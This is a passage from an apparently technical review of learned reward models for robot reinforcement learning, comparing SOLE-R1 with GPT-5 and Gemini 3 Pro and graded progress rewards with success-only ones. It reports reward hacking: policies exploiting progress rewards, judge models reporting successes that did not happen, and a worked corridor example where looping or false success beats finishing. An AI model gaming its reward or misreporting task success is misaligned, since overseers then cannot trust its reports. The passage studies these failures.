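At each step, Schroeder and colleagues' model, SOLE-R1, writes a short explanation of what has changed and then estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers used this estimate as the only reward for robots that started with random actions and had no demonstrations. The robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of 40 tasks. They did so on 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro, two general models from 2025.

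For the tasks that robots failed to learn, Schroeder and colleagues compared the progress each model reported with the true result. High reported progress with little true success means that the policy had exploited the reward. If both were low, the reward had recognised failure but given too little guidance. The general models mostly failed in the first way and SOLE-R1 in the second. The researchers also reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand and sorted the errors by their main cause:

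| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| missed a brief event, such as a first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| could not tell the state of a partly hidden object | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show how often each model was wrong. Retraining SOLE-R1 without parts of its data or method gave clearer evidence about causes. When the researchers left out simulated failures, which they had made by inserting random actions into demonstrations, policies exploited the reward much more often, even though the training data still included successful videos played partly in reverse. When they left out the written explanations, the reward became flatter and noisier, and more robots failed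 for lack of guidance.

### Yes-or-no rewards and graded progress

Rewards for graded progress help most when a beginner rarely succeeds. On two simulated tasks, Liang and colleagues found that robots learned two to four times as efficiently with a version of Robometer's progress reward as with a true reward given only for success. RoboReward's five-point scores worked no better than a success-only reward when used to train policies on a fixed mixture of good and poor demonstrations, partly because the scale is too coarse to register small improvements.

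Like Hlynsson and Wiskott's predictions, progress rewards can make wandering more rewarding than finishing, unless each step carries a penalty. Suppose entering cells 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor earns 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and reaching cell 4 ends the episode. With gamma at 0.9, an agent in cell 3 gets a discounted return of 1 for finishing and 4.9 for walking back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. A penalty of 1 per step changes these returns to 0 and −5.1, which makes finishing the better choice. Robometer's recipe includes a per-step penalty, but the penalty also makes a false success attractive, because ending the episode stops it.

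In the drawer problem, wrong-object failures rose by about 11 percentage points whether the reward was a success probability, a five-point score or a progress estimate. All three rewards came from models that could recognise a drawer opening but could not reliably tell which drawer the instruction meant. Gumbsch and colleagues found that their corrected yes-or-no judge beat several graded models, including RoboReward, but their experiments gave rewards only at the end of each episode, which removed the main advantage of grading.

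Progress is also harder to label than success. Robometer's training labels for demonstrations rise steadily with time, so a frame halfway through a video is labeled as half the task done even if the robot has been standing still. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, warn against treating elapsed time as progress in this way. They also point out that averaging over bins fails when an image could come from two different stages. If those stages are at 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. Their model uses information from earlier frames and picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate.

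To replace labels based on time, they divided 3,156 real robot episodes into stages and marked mistakes such as empty grasps and dropped objects. The labelled progress falls during a mistake and rises again as the robot recovers. But every episode eventually succeeds, so the data contain no examples of a robot finishing the wrong task.
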